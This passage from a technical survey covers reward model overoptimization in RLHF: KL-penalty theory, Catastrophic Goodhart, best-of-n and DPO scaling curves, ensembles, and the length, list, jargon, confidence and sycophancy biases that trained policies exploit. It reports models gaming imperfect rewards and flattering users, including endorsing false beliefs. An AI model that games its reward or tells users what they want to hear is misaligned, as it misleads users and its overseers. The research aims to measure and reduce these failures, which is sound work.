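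If the exploit starts with a probability of one in a million and all other responses have equal rewards, it becomes as likely as all the others combined when its reward advantage is β log(1,000,000), or about 1.4 at β = 0.1. With a gap of 1.4, a reward model trained on comparisons predicts that people would prefer the exploit about 80% of the time. The exploit's share of responses rises abruptly around that point, from about 2% at an advantage of 1.0 to 99.8% at 2.0. A flattering answer that starts at 5% reaches half at an advantage of only 0.3.

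The formula for the optimal policy contains only the reward, the initial policy and the penalty weight β, so it doesn't predict how long training takes to produce a given response. Sampling changes how soon an exploit appears in training, but not the policy an ideal optimizer eventually reaches, which the objective determines. Without the penalty, that policy puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring responses, however rare they were at the start.

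Real training may not reach this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a language model often cannot represent π* exactly, and that with a small β it tends to concentrate on a few high-reward outputs, because repeating one output is easy to learn. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training on error-prone automatic checks. With no penalty, bad outputs disappear if the checks' noise is below a sharp threshold, but eventually replace all good outputs if it is above. Above the threshold, any positive β preserves a stable mixture of good and bad outputs, though the share of good outputs approaches zero as β shrinks.

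### When a small KL divergence allows a large error

The KL penalty is based on the assumption that a policy close to its starting point cannot gain much from the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this assumption fails when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

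Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by about 1.5 with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats from the original policy. Producing errors above one million once in a million responses gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00003 nats. With large enough errors, a policy can reach any average proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, even though its responses are no better than the original ones.

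Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, and they note that whether training finds one depends on its dynamics. Sampling should make them harder to find. In the example, an error above one million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so no training run would sample one. But a million samples would typically include an error of around 100, and producing errors that large in 1% of responses gives the same gain of 1.5 with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. That divergence is still very small, so sampling would delay the worst outcome without making the penalty effective.

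If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that the ideal policy's true quality rises without limit as β shrinks toward zero. To see whether errors are light-tailed in practice, they used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly followed a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed, but it was unclear whether one model's scores on random tokens were light-tailed.

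They also ran a gradient-guided search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own text, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340 nats. At β = 0.1, the formula for π* implies that a sequence this improbable would need a reward advantage of about 134 to take half of the ideal policy's probability, but its advantage was only 1.9. Producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, as much as choosing the best of 1.7 million samples, and would raise the average reward by only 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it may have missed some that exploit the reward model more effectively. Still, the result suggests that the KL penalty is very effective against gibberish and much less so against plausible text that the reward model overrates.

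If reward models are light-tailed, the theorem seems to rule out the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think it occurred because errors and quality are not independent. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes errors only on responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all of the highest proxy scores then go to middling responses with large errors. Average quality cannot rise above 1 however hard one selects on the proxy, even though the errors are light-tailed.

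### Reward variance and helpful errors

The speed of training also depends on how much the reward model's scores differ among the responses that the policy commonly produces. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this by the variance of its scores over the policy's samples. They prove that the time needed to raise any reward, proxy or gold, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore raises the minimum time tenfold.

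A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still lead to slow learning if the rewards differ by tiny amounts. Razin and colleagues show that such a model can be arbitrarily slower at improving the true reward than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The variance of the rewards also depends on the policy, so the same reward model may improve one language model quickly and another slowly.

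Low variance slows both improvement and exploitation, so a slow rise in the proxy reward does not show that training is protected against exploitation. A rare exploit also adds little to the variance. In the three-response example, the exploit has by far the highest reward but contributes only about 0.2% of the variance, so the early speed of training depends almost entirely on the flattering answer.

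Shang and colleagues show that wrongly scoring a response below the policy's average is usually harmless, because the response loses probability anyway. Underrating a mediocre response can even help. In one of their simulations, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all others had −1. When the mediocre response was initially much more likely than the best one, the policy moved toward it and stayed there for a long time. Lowering the mediocre response's reward to −1 made the rewards less accurate, but the policy then moved directly to the best response.

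They found the same effect when they trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting rules in each response. When one rule was initially much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could leave the model following only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that satisfied both rules could teach it to follow both. Withholding partial credit also removes the intermediate rewards that can lead a model to rare exploits, but it slows progress toward rare good answers for the same reason.

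The theory still predicts only weakly which reward models work best. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models and adjusted the usual accuracy measure to exclude errors that should be harmless. The new measure usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with actual gains stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help.

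### Making the reward itself coarser

Rounding a reward model's scores makes the reward discrete as well. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that reward models are oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good answers. For a prompt asking for a 2019 Wimbledon champion, the reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles there that year. It gave Jack Sock, who did not, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

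GRPO can turn small differences in reward between equally good responses into strong training signals. Suppose four of eight equally good responses score 1.00 and the other four score 1.02. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −1 and +1, the same values that scores of 0 and 10 would give. If the four higher-scoring responses share a stylistic quirk, the policy learns to produce it.

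To prevent this, Viswanathan and colleagues estimate how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four times with a random 2% of its internal units switched off. They then group responses whose scores are probably equivalent and replace each score with its group's rank. When all eight responses fall into one group, they get the same reward and cause no update.

In a controlled test, a reward model learned from comparisons of which 80% favored following instructions correctly and 20% favored hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores improved at first, then filled its answers with hedges and followed instructions less well. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept most of its accuracy. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well when 10% of the comparisons favored hedging but very badly when 20% did.

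Viswanathan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four public reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, testing each policy on three benchmarks. Grouping improved 10 of the 24 results by more than one standard deviation and made none significantly worse. But with three runs per setting, this test could miss real harm. For example, average accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4% in one case because one run learned to answer the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. They also warn that coarser rewards may slow learning and lower a model's peak ability.

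The theory assumes that the reward model's errors are always smaller than half the gap between adjacent quality levels. Under that assumption, a better response never scores below a worse one, and grouping scores with the right thresholds removes the errors completely. Grouping is therefore best suited to correcting the reward model's small, frequent preferences for one style over another. If the reward model overrates a flattering answer by a wide margin, the answer still lands in a higher group, and training still reinforces it.

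## Experiments that measure overoptimization against a stand-in for true quality

Researchers study overoptimization by optimizing against a fixed reward model by increasing amounts and measuring the gold reward, a stand-in for true quality, at each stage. In most of these experiments, the optimization uses only the reward model's scores, so they test directly whether sampling prevents exploitation.

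### From human judges to a gold reward model

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. People then compared each policy's summaries with those Reddit users had written for the same posts. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

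They also tested best-of-n, drawing up to 2,048 summaries per post. One measure they selected on was ROUGE, which counts the word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner, and at a lower level, when they selected on ROUGE than when they selected on any of the reward models. ROUGE has no gradient with respect to the text, so an input gradient cannot have caused the decline.

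Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. Their proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most of their policies had 1.2 billion. In each comparison, they always labeled the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They then shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

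One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a proxy with 12 million parameters, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. Its proxy score was 0.95 and its gold score was 0.55.

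The tornado answer is an on-manifold exploit, a readable sentence that the initial policy wrote without any reward training. The pothole answer shows a weakness of the method, because the gold model scored it above the correct answer. The gold model and its proxies were all built on GPT-3 models, so they may share some mistakes. A policy that exploited a shared mistake would appear to improve, so these experiments can underestimate how much overoptimization people would see.

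### The curves and where they peak

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The earlier formula for best-of-n follows from how it selects responses. Rank all the responses the policy could write by proxy score, and let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, while the best of n has probability density n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density:

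KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n samples. The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. At large n, each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

The formula assumes that no two responses tie. With ties it is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) presents it as one. The bound can be far too high. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the policy has only two responses, each with probability one half. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. Ties matter less for long responses, which seldom repeat exactly.

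Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gold scores well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they are

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and differ between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Broadly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it still predicted the gold scores well. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

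Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance where the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β exp(α/β − 1).

Under the same formulas, the gold score for best-of-n falls back to its starting value of zero at twice the peak's distance, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, this happens at e times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

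The following example uses invented coefficients that give the two methods peaks of similar height: α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.54 and β = 0.18 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 55 | −3.6 | 1.33 (peak) |

Best-of-n would need about 1,400 samples per prompt to reach its peak here, and about 200 billion to lose all its gains. This sampling requirement limits how far anyone can overoptimize with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because a policy can keep drifting as long as training continues.

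Larger reward models had smaller values of β, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed with reward model size. Because β appears inside an exponential, a small decrease in it can change the peak substantially. In the example, lowering β from 0.18 to 0.16 moves the reinforcement learning peak from 55 to about 116 nats and raises its height from 1.33 to 1.72.

The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better responses than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that larger policies do not exploit a reward model faster than smaller ones.

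### Why the gold score falls

As Kwa and colleagues' theorem on light-tailed errors suggests, random error would not produce these curves by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed around zero. Among responses with a proxy score of p, the average quality is

p · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, quality rises by half a point for each additional point of proxy score. The proxy score rises more than quality does, but selecting on it more strongly always increases quality.

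Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

When n is large, best-of-n can favor responses that are rare in the reward model's training data, even though the initial policy writes every candidate. Gao and colleagues trained most of their proxy reward models on 90,000 comparisons, or 180,000 responses. Only about 180 of those would rank in the top 0.1% for their prompt, which is where the best of 1,000 typically comes from.

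### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n compared

Reinforcement learning improved and overoptimized more slowly than best-of-n per nat of KL divergence from the initial policy. Neither method uses the reward model's input gradient, so something else caused the difference. Gao and colleagues point out that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy the previous one produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence comes from changes to the text that don't affect either reward.

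This inefficiency comes from the training process, not the objective. The ideal KL-penalized policy, π*, has the highest average proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence, so it would improve at least as fast per nat as best-of-n. Most of Gao and colleagues' PPO runs had no KL penalty, so there was little to discourage irrelevant changes.

The two methods look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that human judges rated PPO and best-of-n summaries similarly at the same average reward, although the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that proxy and gold scores were related in a similar way for both methods. However, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, and it later reached a higher peak.

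If two methods that both use only reward scores can differ this much per nat of KL divergence, a similar difference between PPO and a pathwise method would not show that access to the reward model's gradient caused it.

The best-of-n results are also a strong test of the manifold premise. Best-of-n returns only responses the initial policy wrote, so its outputs stay as close as possible to the policy's ordinary text. Gold scores still fell when Gao and colleagues selected hard enough, so neither staying close to ordinary text nor withholding the gradient prevents overoptimization.

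These experiments cannot show whether sampling slows overoptimization, because none of them included a pathwise method. If a policy had been trained through the reward model's gradient, its gold score might have peaked much earlier, at a lower value, or at about the same point. Testing this would require a pathwise run with the same initial policy, proxy and gold model.

### Fresh comparisons and ensembles

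Developers can delay the fall by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d (α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, is the gain from retraining. With the example coefficients, four rounds would add about 1.8 to the peak score of 1.33. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances are additive across rounds. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

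Training several reward models and combining their scores is a remedy that takes fewer resources. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They compared using the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

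Suppose four of the five models score an exploit at 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the fifth overrates it at 3.0. An ordinary good response gets 0.5 from all five. The exploit has the higher mean, 0.76, so averaging still rewards it. Taking the lowest score gives the exploit 0.1, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives it 0.13. Both methods favor the ordinary response, because an exploit has to fool all five models to score well.

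Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model that other researchers had trained on human preferences. In some experiments, they mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, they found no overoptimization when they took the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models or penalized variance among the scores. Averaging the scores did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single reward model.

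Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. The two conservative methods reduced it but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the policy's performance.

Reward-model ensembles help only if their members make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not stop, because every member made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed in their pretraining seeds did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but shared errors remained. Consistent with this result, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble that averages its members' scores grows, its optimal policy approaches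 the optimal policy for the members' long-run average reward. Adding members therefore does not correct a bias in that average.

Coste and colleagues' setup may have favored ensembles, since random mislabeling does not bias the reward models toward any particular style. Human comparisons can contain a consistent bias that every model in the ensemble learns.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

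Some training methods do not use a separate reward model at all. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the ideal policy, π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + constant

β is the weight of the KL penalty, as in earlier sections. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant and gives a loss that depends only on the policy's probabilities for the two responses in each comparison. The policy acts as its own reward model and trains on a fixed set of compared responses, without generating new ones.

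Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. Their stand-in for true quality was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one.

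All three methods overoptimized. As policies moved further from their starting point, their performance improved and then declined. Many runs with weak penalties peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fit these results well, but the form of their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fit about equally well. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence about which kind of optimization produced it.

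Rafailov and colleagues say the decline occurs because many different policies fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contains two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. The loss is at its minimum whenever training has multiplied the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. The policy can do this by splitting all the probability between A and B or by moving nearly all of it to C, which no one has judged. In a small simulation, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

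These results show that overoptimization requires neither a separate reward model nor its input gradient. They also suggest one way that sampling could help. If a policy in ordinary RLHF starts to write C, then C appears in the training samples and the reward model scores it, so a low score would reduce its probability. DPO on fixed data has no such correction. Rafailov and colleagues did not run PPO alongside these methods, so their experiments do not measure how much the correction helps.

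### When best-of-n rises and then falls

The average gold score under best-of-n depends only on how gold scores vary with position in the proxy ranking. Let g(u) be the average gold score at position u. The best of n then has an expected gold score of

f(n) = ∫ g(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

For example, let g(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. Quality rises with proxy score until about the 95th percentile, then drops to zero at the top. The integral is f(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100). The expected gold score is 0.49 for one random response, 0.82 for the best of 10, 0.49 for the best of 100, and 0.09 for the best of 1,000. The reward model ranks most responses correctly, but the highest-scoring response in a large sample usually comes from the top 5% or so, where quality falls as proxy score rises.

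In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that f has at most one turning point for any bounded gold reward. They conclude that f follows this pattern, rising and then falling, if quality increases with proxy score at the bottom of the ranking and decreases at the top.

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the gold score is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and above the 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. The expected gold score is then 0.40 for a single response, 0.60 for the best of 3, 0.01 for the best of 50 and nearly 1 for the best of 100,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if quality has a single peak along the proxy ranking, as in the first example. Even then, if that peak is low in the ranking, the expected gold score under best-of-n may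 fall as n grows without ever rising first.

A single peak makes the best setting easy to find. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, estimates g from a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores, then solves for the n at which f stops rising. In the first example it would return n = 10. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n candidates at random, with probability increasing exponentially with its score.

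Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy wrong only for its highest-scoring responses. When the errors were confined to the top 5%, soft best-of-n tuned with HedgeTune had a 10% higher expected gold score than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onward. They also trained small reward models on labels from a gold model, and tuning found the peak gold score in the cases where hacking appeared. Where the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was not to select among responses at all. HedgeTune requires gold scores for calibration, so it limits overoptimization only to the extent that developers can measure true quality.

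### How the amount of preference data limits the peak

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they did not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learned from M comparisons, and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is at most K, the average gain in gold reward is at most

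σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The limit from the data has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of those it has data on. The largest of N normally distributed values is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which grows very slowly. With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

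The formula also suggests stopping once K exceeds roughly log(pM), because moving the policy further cannot raise the limit but can still increase exploitation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a fixed policy, applied best-of-n, and recorded the highest average gold score over all values of n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. With noisy labels, log M fit the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did. The data clearly support very slow growth, but the evidence for the exact square-root form is weaker, especially for the smallest proxy.

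Reweighting the same responses to approximate the ideal KL-penalized policy gave similar results. The experiments did not include training any policies, which was left for future work.

In the simplified model, the limit applies no matter how the policy is found, so it would also apply to a policy trained through the reward model's gradient. Real reward models can do better than the simplified model allows because they generalize from the responses they have seen to similar ones. The limit also concerns only the highest possible gain, so two training methods with the same limit could still differ in how close they come to it, how soon their gold scores peak and how far those scores fall afterward.

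## Length, style and sycophancy as exploits found by sampling

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model writes some answers that are too long, some that turn a simple point into a list, and some that agree with whatever the user believes. When the reward model overrates these answers, they are on-manifold exploits, and training can reinforce them without an input gradient.

The size of the effect depends only on the starting policy and the scores, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Let g(y) be 1 if a response has some trait, such as endorsing a user's false belief, and 0 if it does not. Between the starting policy and the ideal KL-penalized policy π*, the share of responses with the trait changes by

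Cov(g(y), exp(r(y)/β)) / E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where the covariance and the average are both over responses from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the change is n · Cov(g(y), uⁿ⁻¹), where u is the response's position in the reward ranking. In both cases the trait spreads if it is overrepresented among the highest-scoring responses that the starting policy writes.

A few samples per prompt are enough to exploit a reward model's preference for flattery. Suppose 20% of all answers flatter the user, and the share rises steadily from zero at the bottom of the reward ranking to 40% at the top. The highest-ranked of 4 answers is then flattering 32% of the time, and the highest-ranked of 16 about 38% of the time. Unlimited sampling would raise the rate to 40%, so 4 samples produce more than half of the possible increase.

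### How much of PPO's gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained in PPO came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgments of long answers to general questions; Stack, with technical questions and upvotes from StackExchange; and RLCD, with conversations and automatically generated preferences. They sorted responses from before and after training by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards within each bin. Responses in a bin are nearly equal in length, so added length can explain little of any rise in reward there.

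| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average length of the longest of 8 samples from the starting policy | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

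The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A stronger KL penalty made the lengths overlap more, and the figure rose to 15%, which is still small. On Stack, the starting answers were already near the length limit, so PPO had less room to gain reward by lengthening them.

On RLCD, the trained policy wrote shorter answers than the longest of eight samples from the starting policy, and on Stack the two lengths were nearly equal. The starting policy was therefore already writing some answers of the length that training favored. On WebGPT, the trained policy's answers were well beyond the starting policy's range, as one would expect if each round of updates makes longer answers easier to sample.

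The last row of the table comes from a reward that depends only on the number of tokens, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest at a target length L. This reward has no useful gradient with respect to the text, yet training on it with PPO produced most of the improvement obtained with the learned reward model. The judges were language models simulating human preferences, and they may have favored long answers. But the policy trained on length also beat the longest-of-eight baseline on all three datasets, even where its answers were shorter, so it had learned more than to write longer answers.

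Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive padding would move the policy far from its starting point, so adding description was the way to lengthen an answer with the smallest penalty. Removing the penalty lowered the win rates to 53%, 58% and 51%, which modestly supports the idea that the penalty steers training toward fluent exploits.

The bias came mainly from the reward models. Within a batch, the correlation between score and length was between 0.55 and 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the correlation fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. They also tried tripling PPO's KL penalty, skipping long answers and penalizing length. These changes made answers shorter than under standard PPO, but still longer than the starting policy's. On WebGPT and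 Stack, the length penalty stopped the reward from rising.

### What happened when developers penalized length

Later work has made length easier to control, but controlling it has not ended exploitation. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and the model still overoptimized, possibly more than without it. The corrected model won more comparisons after adjusting for length, but it did worse than the uncorrected model close to the starting policy. Length also explained more of the implicit reward in their smallest model than in the larger ones, which suggests that weaker models rely more on simple features.

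In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show one exploit replacing another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against a strong public reward model from the Skywork family, with a length penalty that subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds. With the penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. In the runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

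Features such as length and confidence partly indicate quality and correlate with each other, so removing the reward for one can increase what a policy gains by exploiting another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts it to another feature, even if the true reward of every response is known. To tell them apart, developers have to optimize a policy against the corrected reward and measure several traits in its outputs. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

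Some recent reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing wrong answers with concise and wordy correct ones. An older model favored wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalized wordiness so much that they too often chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one. A policy trained on those models could exploit them by leaving things out.

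### Lists, jargon and confident wording

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured style preferences by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. The model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions in a comparison had been through the rewriter. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided which version was better.

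The reward models tested chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. A policy that learns to write more lists may therefore be giving people what they want, but one that learns to write more jargon is probably exploiting the reward model.

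The human comparisons used to train these reward models contained much weaker preferences. When only one of two answers had jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a reward model a strong format preference. Best-of-n and repeated rounds of DPO on newly generated responses then exploited this preference easily, since changing the format is usually easier than improving the answer.

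These errors also appear without any rewriting. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of existing chatbot answers in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted one. A policy that writes similar answers will produce such pairs in ordinary sampling.

Reward models also favor confident-sounding answers. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, and the reward models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models preferred the one without the hedge. Fein and colleagues reduced this bias and the length bias by removing a single direction from the reward model's activations. The method did not work well for sycophancy or for a preference for the writing styles of particular language models.

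A bias in a reward model does not guarantee that training will amplify it. The Skywork model that Lamparth and colleagues trained against was one of the five that preferred confident errors, yet the policy's confidence stayed at its original level until they penalized length. Other features may have been easier ways to increase the reward. Tests on fixed pairs of answers can show which exploits are available, but only a training run can show which ones a policy will learn.

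### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human preferences contribute to it. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's training data for 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which response people had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability that people would choose a response by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful responses.

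Optimizing against the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n, with up to 32 samples from a version of Claude 1.3, made responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes about a poem's author and to praise a text more when the user liked it. The two procedures used different starting policies and prompts, so these results do not show that reinforcement learning is worse than best-of-n. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

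In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether the reward model could pick out truthful responses. They prompted a model to agree with users' misconceptions and sampled 4,096 responses for each. For about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, no sampled response was truthful, so even a perfect judge of truthfulness would have chosen a sycophantic one. The Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic response for about 75%. For roughly half of these misconceptions, therefore, it ranked a sycophantic response above an available truthful one.

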